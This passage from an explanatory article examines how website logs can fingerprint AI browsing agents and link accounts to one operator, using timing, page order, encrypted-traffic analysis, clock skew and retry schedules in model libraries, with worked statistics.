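If the waits were perfectly uniform, comparing the agents' shortest waits would distinguish them faster than comparing their averages. The 31-second agent never waits less than 24.8 seconds, but about one in 15 of the 30-second agent's waits is shorter than that. The chance that the 30-second agent would have no waits that short in 100 is about one in 1,000. But a real interval usually includes page loading and inference time as well as the timer, and variation in those blurs the limits.

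More data make the estimate of the setting more precise but do not show who chose it. With 1,200 intervals, the administrator could measure the 30-second agent's average to within about a tenth of a second. But if 30 seconds is the default in a popular harness, the agents of everyone who left the setting unchanged will match. One operator can also give two agents different waits, so a clear difference in timing doesn't show that two agents have different operators.

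### What timing alone can identify

In the experiment with 14 models in one harness, timing was the most important part of the fingerprint, and the models differed more in their pauses than in their actions. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured each feature's importance with SHAP values, which divide a classifier's output among its features. On the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, the leading features included the standard deviation of the intervals, the average time between clicks and the time before the first action.

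Some of that difference may come from the servers, because nine of the models ran on the researchers' own machine, with two Nvidia H100 GPUs, and the other five ran on companies' servers. A feature's importance also doesn't show how well a classifier would do with timing alone.

Kang and colleagues tested this directly with their system, MARK. They gave a classifier nine features based on the times of requests, such as the median interval, the request rate and the time spent on each page. The sources were their six agents, 30 people and three conventional web crawlers. The classifier identified the source of a complete run with an accuracy of 0.857, where guessing would give 0.1. The F1 scores for each source varied widely:

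| Source | Timing | Connection details | Request headers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.949 | 0.462 | 0.439 |
| Claude | 0.903 | 0.484 | 0.556 |
| Gemini | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Skyvern | 0.793 | 0.984 | 0.966 |
| Browser Use | 0.750 | 0.984 | 1 |
| AutoGen | 0.716 | 0.565 | 0.983 |
| People | 0.542 | 0.966 | 0.952 |
| Three crawlers | 0.984–1 | 1 | 1 |

Timing was most useful for telling apart the three company agents, whose connection details and headers were nearly identical. Claude's agent sent requests quickly and at a similar rate in every run, while Gemini's was slow but even. ChatGPT's agent sent short bursts of requests between long pauses, and seven of its 30 runs took roughly 700 seconds. Kang and colleagues suggest the agent was waiting for confirmation or reasoning at length.

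The crawlers raise the average considerably. They follow links without operating the page, and almost any method can recognise them. Without the crawlers, the mean F1 for timing is 0.79 across the six agents and the people.

The score for people, 0.542, is the most worrying for a website. It doesn't separate people mistaken for agents from agents mistaken for people, but a site that blocked visitors on timing alone would risk blocking customers. In agent sessions studied by Akamai, a content-delivery and security company, gaps of two to three seconds often separated mouse events. The people whom Akamai's model mistook for agents tended to open a page, click one link and leave, which may be too little activity to distinguish them from agents.

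Timing analysis also requires a long visit. In Kang and colleagues' test, macro F1 was about 0.3 after the first few requests, and timing remained unreliable throughout the first 30. One reason is that a few intervals give a very rough estimate of how much an agent's pauses vary. If the intervals are normally distributed, their estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 24% after ten intervals and 7% after 100.

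The agents may also have run on different kinds of machine. AutoGen and the three company agents preferred one encryption method, while Browser Use and Skyvern preferred another. Kang and colleagues attribute this difference to the host machines. If so, some of the differences in speed may also come from the hosts. They warn that timing may also change with the task, the network and the version of the agent.

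### Random delays between actions

Lugoloobi and colleagues inserted random delays between the agents' actions to see how much identification depended on timing. They drew each delay from a uniform distribution and repeated the test with longer delays. The original classifier's macro F1 fell sharply as the delays grew, but retraining on delayed traces restored most of it on all four task collections.

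An example shows why both results are possible. Suppose model A takes five seconds per action on average and model B takes seven, each with a standard deviation of one second. A random delay of between zero and five seconds raises their averages to 7.5 and 9.5, so a classifier trained on the original traces will tend to mistake A for B. But the averages are still two seconds apart, so a classifier trained on delayed traces can tell the models apart. The delay raises the standard deviation of the intervals to about 1.75 seconds, but over 50 intervals the standard error of each average is only a quarter of a second.

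After Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained the classifier on traces with five-second delays, it relied more on the spread of click positions, the share of clicks that landed on links and the use of keys such as Enter. Some variation in timing remained useful.

As with a new harness, the recovery depends on labelled examples, which a website doesn't have when delayed traces come from an unknown agent.

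### A change of serving software

Models run in an inference engine, a program that schedules requests and manages GPU memory. A classifier that seems to identify the model might be identifying the engine instead. To test this, Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three models in two engines, vLLM and SGLang, and kept the Browser Use harness, tasks and browser settings the same. They also trained classifiers on timing features alone and on action features alone. With three models, guessing gives a macro F1 of 0.33.

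| Training data | Test data | All features | Timing only | Actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | SGLang | 0.843 | 0.848 | 0.702 |
| Both engines | SGLang | 0.936 | 0.937 | 0.706 |
| SGLang | vLLM | 0.829 | 0.802 | 0.727 |
| Both engines | vLLM | 0.968 | 0.934 | 0.735 |

A classifier trained on one engine still recognised the models well in the other, even from timing alone. The engine did affect the timing, though. Training on both engines raised the timing-only scores by 0.09 and 0.13, but hardly changed the scores based on actions, meaning what the models clicked and typed.

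The three models also differed greatly in size. GLM-4.6V has 106 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and GLM-4.6V-Flash has 9 billion. Gemma-4-26B has 26 billion but uses only about 4 billion at a time. Models of such different sizes usually run at different speeds on the same hardware, which makes them easier to tell apart by timing than models of similar size.

Lugoloobi and colleagues did not vary the type of GPU or the location of the servers, and they note that either could change the intervals. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether an agent would keep its timing fingerprint if its operator moved the same model to faster GPUs or another continent. If the fingerprint changed, one operator's agents could look unrelated because they ran in different data centres.

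### Intervals between tokens

A website records only the total time that a model takes to choose an action. A network observer between the harness and the provider can sometimes break that time down. Many providers stream a response as the model generates it, so the timing of the encrypted packets roughly follows that of the tokens. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) proposed identifying models by the intervals between their tokens. Other methods usually analyse the text itself, which an adversary can manipulate.

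In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested how well an observer could identify a model from encrypted traffic. They sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models and computed 168 statistics on the size, timing, direction and grouping of the packets in each exchange. When they kept the prompt fixed, their classifier identified the model with a balanced accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the share of exchanges labelled correctly for each model, averaged across the models.

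The figure is for all the statistics together, so it doesn't show how much timing contributed. The test was also closed-set, with all the models running in one laboratory's environment. Pouryousef and colleagues found that rewording the prompt weakened the models' signatures without removing them.

The same packets also carry information about the prompt. When Pouryousef and colleagues kept the model fixed instead, they classified prompts into six categories, such as summarising and writing code, with an average accuracy of 76.7%. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or inferred the topics of conversations with 28 models from packet sizes and timing, often scoring above 98% on a measure that combines finding the target topic with avoiding false alarms.

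Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, showed that timing alone can reveal a difference between two prompts. They asked GPT-3.5 either for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random numbers, and recorded only the delays between packets. After 250 examples of each request, their classifier told the two apart with 94.7% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Some methods of speeding up inference generate predictable text faster, so the delays between packets can differ between a list that counts upwards and a random one.

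Carlini and Nasr also found that one packet can contain several tokens, so packet intervals are not a direct measure of the time per token. For these reasons, a matching rhythm may mean that two agents use the same model, do the same work or both. To separate these explanations, an observer has to compare agents on similar tasks.

### AgentPrint

An agent's traffic has a larger structure than the stream of tokens, because the agent also searches, runs code and calls outside services. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system built to recognise that structure in the encrypted traffic between a user and an agent service. The study covers GPTs, which are ChatGPT agents that people customise with instructions, files and tools. An agent that draws diagrams might send a short text, call another company's service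 and then send nothing for a while. An agent that makes images might send a description, pause and finish with a large burst of data.

AgentPrint divides each conversation into 1,800 equal time slices and counts the packets and bytes travelling in each direction during each slice. It then uses a neural network to find patterns in these counts. It reached a macro F1 of 0.866 at identifying which of 50 agents produced the traffic, and 0.924 at identifying which of five kinds of activity an agent was carrying out. Because AgentPrint uses the amount of data as well as its timing, these scores aren't directly comparable with Kang and colleagues' timing-only result.

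Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts that would make each agent use its special functions, because an agent that writes emails may behave like any other chatbot when asked about a headache. They also assumed that the user talks to one agent at a time and that the observer can tell when a conversation starts. Everyday traffic would often be messier, but performance held up fairly well when the traffic included agents outside the 50, with a median F1 above 0.80.

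The GPTs share a platform and a web interface, so AgentPrint's success shows that instructions and tools can leave a recognisable pattern of their own. The fingerprint can therefore reflect choices made by the person who set up the agent. It doesn't identify the person using the agent, since thousands of people may use the same public GPT. Zhang and colleagues could infer something about users only by combining evidence from several agents. They used the preferences of 49 participants to rank 12 groups of occupations for each person, and the right group was among the top three 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random ranking.

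### Clock skew and individual machines

An older method uses timing to recognise an individual machine. Every computer's clock runs slightly fast or slow, and the rate of this error is its clock skew. *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting* (Kohno, Broido and Claffy, 2005) describes how to measure it from a distance. Many computers include readings of an internal clock in the packets they send over TCP, a basic internet protocol. An observer compares these readings with a reference clock and plots the difference over time. Network delays scatter the points, but the slope of a line fitted to them shows the skew.

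A clock that runs 50 parts per million fast gains 0.18 seconds an hour. Kohno and colleagues found that a machine's clock skew, the rate at which its clock gains or loses time, stayed fairly constant and often differed between machines, even those of the same design. Their measurements were consistent when taken from thousands of miles away and when a machine connected from different places.

The intervals between an agent's actions vary too much to reveal clock skew this small. Over a 30-second wait, a skew of 50 parts per million is 1.5 milliseconds, while the jitter in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 3.46 seconds. Clock skew also comes from a particular piece of hardware, whereas every copy of a harness can have the same 30-second wait, so the two measurements are evidence of different things.

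That distinction is less helpful for agents that run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. Depending on the virtualisation software, virtual machines on the same server may take their time from the same hardware clock and show the same skew. Kohno and colleagues suggested using this to test whether a group of network addresses belonged to virtual machines on one server. In a commercial data centre, however, those virtual machines may belong to different customers. An agent's skew may also change when its virtual machine moves to another server, and software that corrects the clock can disturb the measurement.

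If an agent connects through a proxy that opens its own connection to the website, the clock readings come from the proxy's clock, not the agent's. Two accounts with the same clock skew might therefore be running on one computer, in rented space on the same server, or merely through the same proxy.

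## The order of requests and actions

A shared request order is stronger evidence of common control when fewer unrelated agents would produce it. The shop's two accounts, for example, both open the newest listings first. If the shop sorts its listings by date by default, the agents are only working down the page, as many unrelated agents would. If it sorts them by popularity, both agents had to change the sorting first, which fewer unrelated agents would do.

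Four different orders can appear in a record of a visit:

| Order | Example | What usually determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Pages visited | Home page, list of shoes, a pair of boots | Task, prompt, model, the site's links |
| Resources fetched for one page | Text, stylesheet, script, images | Browser and page |
| Steps within a task | Check the size, add to basket, compare prices | Prompt, model, harness, site |
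| Header fields within one request | Browser name before or after preferred language | Client software |

The order in which an agent requests a page's images and scripts reveals little about its operator. When an agent opens a page in Chromium, the browser reads the page's code and fetches these files by itself, in much the same way for every agent. Older robots often didn't fetch them. AlNoamany, Weigle and Nelson (2013), in *Access Patterns for Robots and Humans in Web Archives*, studied logs from the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. Robots had ten times as many sessions as people but made only five requests for every four by people, because people's browsers also downloaded images and stylesheets. Such files made up 47% of the requests in the main sample, and the researchers removed them before studying the order of pages. If these files are left in, one page view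 can look like a long series of steps.

In *Detecting Web Robots Using Resource Request Patterns*, Doran and Gokhale (2012) presented a detector that distinguishes robots from people by differences in their requests for resources, and they expected it to keep working as robots evolved. Agents that use a full browser probably reduce those differences, because their browsers fetch what a person's browser would.

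The order of header fields can identify client software. Under HTTP/2, a common version of the web's request protocol, each request starts with four fields, such as the method and the path. In 13% of Skyvern's connections, Kang and colleagues found these fields in an order that no other agent used, and they infer that a program other than Chrome sent some of Skyvern's requests. Browser Use made 210 page requests with 209 different orders of the other headers, so that order can't link two sessions. The logging server may have caused this variation, because it was written in Go, whose standard web library doesn't preserve the order of headers. Kang and colleagues suggest that agents rearrange their headers as part of their reasoning, but this is unlikely because the browser normally writes the headers without passing them to the model.

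The order of pages and the order of steps are more promising, because the model, the prompt and the operator can all affect them.

### Routes through a small site

Suppose the shop's home page links to Shoes and Bags. Shoes links to Boots and Sandals, and Bags links to Totes and Backpacks. A breadth-first crawler visits every page one click from the home page before any page two clicks away. It queues the links it finds and always takes the oldest. A depth-first crawler finishes everything under Shoes before it opens Bags. An agent can also work through a list made in advance, or choose each page after seeing the previous one.

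| Method | Pages visited |
|---|---|
| Breadth-first | Home, Shoes, Bags, Boots, Sandals, Totes, Backpacks |
| Depth-first | Home, Shoes, Boots, Sandals, Bags, Totes, Backpacks |
| List made in advance | Backpacks, Boots, Totes |
| One step at a time | Home, Shoes, Boots, Shoes, Sandals |

The agent with the list requests three product pages directly and never opens a category page. If the boots have sold out, it still goes on to the totes. The agent that chooses one step at a time looks for boots, finds that they have sold out, returns to the Shoes page and tries sandals. If the boots had been in stock, its visit would have ended after three pages. An administrator could therefore tell the two agents apart by changing what a page shows and watching whether the route changes. A single trace may not be enough, partly because a browser can redisplay a stored copy of the Shoes page without the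 server recording the return.

Researchers used visitors' routes through a website to detect robots long before language models. In *Discovery of Web Robot Sessions based on their Navigational Patterns* (2001), Tan and Kumar analysed 180,602 sessions on a university department's website. Robots accounted for about 5% of sessions but up to 85% of the pages requested. Their routes depended on their purpose. Search-engine robots tried to cover as much of the site as possible and tended to request pages breadth-first, while programs that saved part of a site for later reading navigated more like people.

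Tan and Kumar measured the width of each session, meaning the number of pages at which a branch of the visit ended, and its depth, the number of pages on the longest branch. After three pages of the small site, the breadth-first crawler's session has a width of 2 and a depth of 2, and the depth-first crawler's has a width of 1 and a depth of 3. After all seven pages, both have a width of 4 and a depth of 3. Width and depth can therefore reveal a crawler's strategy early in a crawl but not once it is complete.

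The measurements also depend on the referrer, a header that identifies the page containing the link a browser followed. Most search-engine robots left it blank, so each page they requested counted as a separate branch. Without referrers, even the depth-first crawler would have a width of 7 and a depth of 1. Some robots may therefore have looked breadth-first only because they omitted the header.

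Tan and Kumar assumed that robots looking for the same information behave alike, whatever identity they present. That assumption helps expose a robot disguised as a browser, but it also implies that two unrelated operators who both want all of a shop's prices may send crawlers along the same route.

Some older contrasts between people and robots don't fit language-model agents. *Web Robot Detection* (2019) assumes that people follow particular topics while robots crawl at random, but an agent looking for boots stays on that topic. In the Wayback Machine logs, about half of robot sessions had only one request, and nearly all the rest went through lists of archived copies without opening any. AlNoamany and colleagues found more variety among people, who often followed links from one archived page to another. An agent that browses for a person may well do the same.

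### The skipped scenario

In a test of six agents by Kang and colleagues, four may have planned their steps in advance. The prompt listed all seven page addresses, but Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last scenario in all 30 runs. Kang and colleagues explain that these four agents plan by listing the addresses before they start, and that the last item on a list is the easiest to drop. AutoGen and Browser Use, which completed the scenario, are closer to choosing one step at a time.

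This explanation is plausible but untested. All six agents received the complete list, and it isn't obvious why planning would make four of them lose the last item 120 times out of 120. The last scenario was also the only one with delayed feedback, a message that appeared 1.5 to 3 seconds after the agent clicked a button. The agents may have had trouble with the delay rather than the page's position.

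The agents may have opened the last page after all. The header data include 210 page requests for each of the four agents, which is exactly seven pages in each of 30 runs. If so, only the record of what they did there is missing. The script on each page stored events in memory and usually sent them when the visitor left. An agent leaves each of the first six pages by moving on to the next, but after the seventh its browser may shut down before the script sends anything. The human participants, by contrast, had instructions to close the tab. Kang and colleagues could separate these explanations by shuffling the scenarios and sending each event immediately.

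Whatever the cause, the gap appeared in every run, so it is a stable feature on this website. It separates four products from the other two but doesn't distinguish the four from one another.

### Measuring how similar two orders are

One way to compare orders is to count transitions, which Brown and Doran (2018), in *Contrasting Web Robot and Human Behaviors with Network Models*, define as pairs of resources that follow one another in a session. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of times that page $j$ follows page $i$, the estimated probability of going from $i$ to $j$ is

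$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}$$

If an agent leaves the Shoes page 20 times, going to Boots 15 times and to Bags five times, the probabilities of those moves are 0.75 and 0.25. An analyst can compare these probabilities for two accounts. If the accounts shop for different things, the analyst can replace each page with its type, such as "list" or "product". This makes the sessions comparable but loses detail, such as whether an agent opens the products in a list from top to bottom or from bottom to top.

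Brown and Doran combined all the transitions in a university's web logs into one network for robots and another for people. The robots' network had nearly twice as many resources but fewer separate pieces, with 1,626 compared with 3,816 for people. Brown and Doran suggest this may be because robots jump between pages that don't link to each other. But the robots also made more than twice as many requests, which gave them more chances to connect the pieces. The networks also include scripts and stylesheets, so some transitions reflect the browser's behaviour rather than the visitor's.

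Other methods compare whole sequences. The longest common subsequence is the longest series of pages that appears in both traces in the same order, even with other pages in between. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one trace into the other. Here are the two crawlers' traces, lined up to match as many pages as possible:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
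|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | Home | Shoes | Bags | Boots | Sandals | – | Totes | Backpacks |
| Depth-first | Home | Shoes | – | Boots | Sandals | Bags | Totes | Backpacks |

Six pages appear in the same order in both traces, so the longest common subsequence has a length of 6. Deleting Bags from its early position and inserting it after Sandals turns the first trace into the second, which takes two edits. One edit wouldn't be enough, because the traces have the same length, so it would have to be a substitution, and they differ in three positions. The edit distance is therefore 2, or 0.29 when divided by the seven pages.

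The crawlers look alike by these two measures, although they follow different rules. Their transitions differ more, since each trace has six and only three appear in both: Home to Shoes, Boots to Sandals, and Totes to Backpacks. A seven-page site limits how much routes can differ, and many sites also require visitors to do things in a certain order, such as filling a basket before paying. An edit distance of 2 therefore means little until the administrator knows how far apart unrelated visitors' routes usually are.

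Many detection systems make little use of the order of requests. Typical features in *Web Robot Detection in Academic Publishing* (2017) include the number of requests, the length of the session and the share of repeated pages. None of these would change if a visitor requested the same pages in a different order. Most of the 41 features that Lugoloobi and colleagues used are also counts, ratios or timings. A few reflect order indirectly, such as the share of page changes made by going back.

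Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads events in sequence. Its macro F1 was 0.02 to 0.13 lower than XGBoost's on all four task collections. It did better than XGBoost, by up to 0.04, when they trained it on one Wikipedia collection and tested it on the other, but not when they did the same with the Amazon collections. These results are weak evidence against the value of order, because the network had at most 2,100 training sessions per collection and received each event's type, timing and position but not the page's address. It also received the 41 features, so the experiment doesn't show how well order would work alone.

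### Common and rare orders

Suppose a page of the shop has eight links and both accounts open all of them in the same order. Many agents start at the top and work down, so the chance that two unrelated agents match is higher than the 1 in $8! = 40{,}320$ it would be if they chose their orders at random.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the match if one party controls both accounts, divided by its probability if the accounts are unrelated. The first probability can't exceed 1. If 60% of unrelated agents follow the displayed order, the ratio for a match on that order is at most

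$$\frac{1}{0.6} \approx 1.7$$

So the match is almost no evidence of common control, even though there are 40,320 possible orders. But if both accounts use an order found in only one of 1,000 unrelated agents, the likelihood ratio can be as high as $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$.

The ratio reaches 1,000 only if the operator's agents always repeat the order. If they repeat it half the time, the ratio is 500. If the software shuffles the links for every session, one operator's agents match no more often than unrelated agents do, and the ratio is 1. An order is useful evidence of common control only if it is rare among unrelated agents and stable within one operator's agents.

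The figure of one in 1,000 also needs evidence. If the administrator has observed 1,000 unrelated agents and one of them used the order, the true share could plausibly be as high as 5.6 in 1,000, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The maximum ratio would then be only about 180. The comparison also has to involve agents with similar tasks, because an order that is rare among all the shop's visitors may be common among agents looking for the cheapest boots.

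The same calculation applies to the scenario that four of Kang and colleagues' six agents skipped. If the six were equally common among a site's visitors and always behaved as they did in the test, two-thirds of unrelated agents would skip it. The ratio for two accounts that both skipped it would therefore be at most 1.5.

### Instructions that prescribe an order

The prompt can directly determine the order of an agent's actions. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with four models in Browser Use on the WebShop tasks. The original prompt let the agents browse Amazon freely, add promising products to the basket and remove them if they found better ones. The new prompt required them to start with one short search, inspect the relevant results in the order displayed, check the requirements on the product pages and avoid unnecessary return visits. They also had to take one action at a time,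 add only the best match to the basket and then stop.

The researchers intended this "prompt normalisation" as a defence, to hide which model was behind the agent.

| Training data | Macro F1, original prompt | Macro F1, new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| New prompt | – | 0.955 |
| Half of each | 0.889 | 0.910 |

With four models, guessing would give a score of about 0.25. The new prompt changed the agents' behaviour enough to halve the original classifier's score, but the models were still easy to tell apart once the classifier had examples of the new behaviour. Agents with the same instructions therefore don't behave identically. They may open results in the same order but differ in how long they pause or where they click.

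The experiment changed several instructions at once, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the prescribed order. The experiment also relied on the models following the procedure, because the harness didn't enforce it.

The drop from 0.917 to 0.443 matters more to an administrator than the recovery, because it shows that a few lines of text, which an operator can write once and give to every agent, can visibly change what those agents do. If the shop's two accounts both started with the last listing and worked backwards, they might be following one operator's instructions. The habit might even survive a change of model, if the new model obeyed them. But Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their classifier to recognise models, so their results don't show how reliably an observer could recognise a prompt.

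Agents run by unrelated people can also behave alike if those people copy the same prompt. The procedure in the experiment is sensible advice, and anyone who pasted it from a tutorial would have an agent that inspects results in the order displayed. An observer who linked Kang and colleagues' agents by the order in which they opened pages would have been right, since one team ran them all, but six strangers using the same prompt would have produced the same order. An instruction with no obvious purpose, such as always opening the eleventh listing first, is better evidence of a link, because neither the task nor the site's layout would lead a stranger to it.

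## Retries after errors

An error can expose parts of an agent's software that run only when something fails. If a page fails to load, the agent may try again at once, wait a while, request something else or leave. The shop's two accounts both wait two, four and then eight seconds before trying again. That match would be good evidence of common control if an operator wrote the schedule, but poor evidence if it came with a library that thousands of unrelated people have installed.

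A record of failed requests can show several aspects of an agent's response:

| Aspect | Example |
|---|---|
| Errors that lead to a retry | The agent retries after "server unavailable" but not after "page not found" |
| Waits | 2, 4 and 8 seconds |
| Number of attempts | Three retries, then no more |
| Changes to the request | The same search again, or "trainers" instead of "running shoes" |
| What follows the last attempt | The agent leaves, opens another page or comes back an hour later |

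Retry schedules helped identify software long before AI agents existed. Under TCP, a computer resends a packet if no acknowledgement arrives, and operating systems differ in how long they wait and how often they try. In the early 2000s, security researchers could recognise an operating system by starting a connection, leaving its reply unacknowledged and timing the repeats. Mail administrators used a related test, greylisting, in which their servers temporarily refused messages from unfamiliar senders. Ordinary mail servers resend a refused message later, but many spam programs of the time did not. Both methods identify a type of software. Companies that run the same mail server with the same settings retry on the same schedule, so a match doesn't show that two messages came from one company.

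### Exponential backoff

A backoff rule sets how long a program waits before each further retry. As Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains, a retry adds work for a server that may be failing because it already has too much. The most common rule doubles the wait each time, up to a cap:

$$b_k = \min(\text{cap},\ \text{base} \times 2^k), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

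The first retry has $k = 0$. With a base of 0.5 seconds and a cap of 8 seconds, the waits are 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 8 seconds.

If programs follow this rule exactly, those that fail at the same moment also retry at the same moments. The hosting company Vercel gives Google Cloud's outage of June 2025 as an example. Tasks restarted without randomised waits and overloaded a database, and recovery took about two hours and 40 minutes in one region, compared with roughly 40 minutes elsewhere. A shared outage and a shared formula could also make fifty separately controlled accounts fail together and return together one, two and four seconds later, which the shop's administrator could mistake for one operator's fleet.

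Jitter spreads the retries out. Brooker, in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, described the method in 2015 for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and by May 2023 most AWS libraries supported it. With full jitter, the wait is uniformly distributed between zero and $b_k$, so the formula gives only an upper bound. Other programs use less randomness. Code from Deno, a system for running JavaScript, covers both cases with one formula:

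$$w_k = (1 - ju)\,b_k$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $j$ sets the amount of jitter. A $j$ of 1 gives full jitter. Anthropic's Python library uses the equivalent of 0.25, so its waits are at most a quarter shorter than the bound, as the code in Supermodel Tools' *_calculate_retry_timeout()* shows. For a base of 0.5 seconds and a cap of 8 seconds, the possible waits in seconds are:

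| Retry | Bound | Full jitter | Jitter of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0–0.5 | 0.375–0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0–1 | 0.75–1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0–2 | 1.5–2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0–4 | 3–4 |
| 5 | 8 | 0–8 | 6–8 |
| 6 | 8 | 0–8 | 6–8 |

With the smaller jitter, the ranges don't overlap until the waits reach the cap, so a 1.7-second wait can only come before the third retry. With full jitter, the same wait could come before the third retry or any later one.

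Descriptions of jitter are sometimes wrong. A comment in Anthropic's code describes it as "plus-or-minus half a second", but the next line of code can only shorten the wait. Mintlify's guide to OpenAI's Python library describes it as 25% either way, but the code in that guide also only shortens the wait. An analyst who relied on either description would expect some first waits longer than 0.5 seconds, which the formula never produces.

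### Finding the schedule from repeated failures

Full jitter hides the bound in any single wait, but the longest of many waits will be close to it. If $n$ waits fall at random between zero and $b$, they divide that range into $n + 1$ gaps with the same average length. The longest wait is one gap short of the end, so its expected value is

$$E[\max] = \frac{n}{n+1}\,b$$

The expected maximum of 19 waits is 95% of the bound. If the longest of 19 first waits is 0.475 seconds, multiplying it by 20/19 gives an estimate of 0.5 seconds for the bound. With a jitter of 0.25, the expected maximum is $b\,(1 - 0.25/(n+1))$, which reaches 95% of the bound after four waits.

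Nineteen waits are easily enough to distinguish a bound of 0.5 seconds from one of 1 second. If the true bound were 1 second, the chance that all 19 would be shorter than 0.5 seconds is about one in 500,000. Nineteen are too few to distinguish 0.5 from 0.52 seconds, because with the higher bound all 19 would be shorter than 0.5 seconds almost half the time.

In the server's log, the gap between sending an error and receiving the next request includes both the client's wait and a network round trip. If the round trip takes 0.1 seconds, a bound of 0.5 seconds looks like 0.6, and a bound of 8 seconds looks like 8.1. With full jitter, some waits are close to zero, so the analyst can use the shortest gap as a rough estimate of the round trip and subtract it.

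Later waits are harder to collect. The sixth wait occurs only if the original request and five retries all fail, so 19 examples require at least 114 failed requests. An administrator could cause these failures by returning errors to suspicious accounts, but some of those accounts may belong to customers. Many agents also give up long before a sixth retry.

### Defaults in widely used libraries

Most developers who call a language model use the model company's library, which retries automatically, instead of writing their own retry rules. The numbers in the table are standard web error codes: 408 means the request timed out, 409 that it conflicted with another, 429 that the client sent too many requests, and 500 or above that the server failed.

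| Software | Retries | Waits before jitter (seconds) | Errors that trigger a retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Python | 2 | 0.5, 1 | Connection errors, timeouts, 408, 409, 429, 500 and above |
| Anthropic, Python | 2 | Short, doubling | The same |
| Google Gen AI, Python | 4 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Network errors, timeouts, 408, 429, 500 and above |
| Strands Agents | 5 | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | Too many requests |

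The OpenAI row combines the documentation of version 2.33 of OpenAI's library with the delays in a copy of OpenAI's source code. That code also caps each wait at 8 seconds, but with only two retries the wait never exceeds 1 second. An observer can't see the cap's effect unless the developer raises the number of retries to at least six, because the fifth wait would be 8 seconds even without the cap.

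Anthropic's *Python SDK* describes its retry rules in almost the same words as OpenAI's documentation, and both companies' code uses the same names for the starting and maximum delays. OpenAI's code comes from Stainless, a service that generates libraries from API descriptions, so the two libraries may well share a template. A retry schedule might therefore not distinguish agents that use different companies' models, let alone agents run by different operators.

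Google's library starts with a longer wait and retries more often, according to Google Cloud's *Retry strategy*. The other two libraries retry after a 409 by default, but Google Cloud advises against this. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, has a much slower schedule. The default in its *Retry Strategies* implies waits totalling just over two minutes if every attempt fails.

These patterns also spread to software that doesn't use the companies' libraries. Temporal's *Retry policy from HTTP responses* includes an example that duplicates OpenAI's retry logic, and OpenAI's *How to handle rate limits* includes sample code that starts with a one-second delay and doubles it. SoftwareMill's *Timeouts and retries* describes a library for the programming language Scala that retries after "the same set" of errors as OpenAI's and Anthropic's libraries. Unlike those two, it doesn't retry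 when a response takes too long, because the server may have already done the work and could charge for it twice. A provider could therefore tell SoftwareMill's library from the other two by whether it retries after a timeout.

In *feat*, a feature request for OpenAI's Python library, Guust-Franssens (2024) pointed out that users could easily change the default number of retries but not the delays. So if two agents both retry seven times, somebody probably chose that setting, but if their waits both start at half a second, they may just use the same library. The pattern of waits can also depend on the library's programming language. In OpenAI's Ruby library, waits grow with the square of the number of retries instead of doubling, according to Mintlify.

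A company can also change the retry schedule for many unrelated clients at once. AWS plans to make new retry rules the default in all its libraries in November 2026. Two accounts may change their retry behaviour in the same week only because their owners installed the same update, and an analyst might mistake this for a sign that one operator reconfigured both.

A server can also set the client's wait by adding a Retry-After header to an error. Anthropic's library follows waits of up to 60 seconds exactly, without jitter, so two clients that both return after 30 seconds may be following the server's instruction. If the header specifies 90 seconds, the library uses its own schedule instead. A server could test both values to distinguish the library from software that follows longer waits.

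Recent failures can also affect how an agent retries. AWS's libraries have limited retries since 2016 with a token bucket, a budget that retries use up, according to Amazon Builders' Library. Once the budget is empty, the client can retry only at a fixed rate, so an agent at the start of an outage may behave differently from an identical agent that has been failing for ten minutes. The wait can also depend on the type of error. AWS says that in one of its libraries, still in developer preview, the base wait is 50 milliseconds for most errors but 1 second when the server reports too many requests.

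### Who can see a retry

The schedules in the table apply to calls from an agent to its model's provider, which the shop's website never receives. Suppose the agent has just opened a product page and asks the model what to do next. The provider returns an error twice and answers on the third attempt. The provider logs three requests, but the only trace in the website's log is a longer pause. With OpenAI's default delays and a jitter of 0.25, the two waits lengthen the pause by between 1.1 and 1.5 seconds, plus the time taken by the failed calls. If the agent's pauses normally vary by about a second, the administrator can't tell that anything went wrong.

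Timeouts leave a larger gap. By default, OpenAI's and Anthropic's libraries time out a request after ten minutes and then retry it twice, so an agent could send a website no requests for half an hour before its harness received an error. A timeout might also explain the ChatGPT agent's unusually long runs of roughly 700 seconds in the experiment by Kang and colleagues. One ten-minute timeout in a run that otherwise took 100 seconds would produce the same total, and it would look the same in the website's records as a long bout of reasoning.

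A model provider's outage can make unrelated agents pause at the same time on every website they use. If the shop's two accounts stop sending requests at 14:05 and resume at 14:20, they may share a model provider and nothing else. The administrator could check whether other suspected agents paused at the same time.

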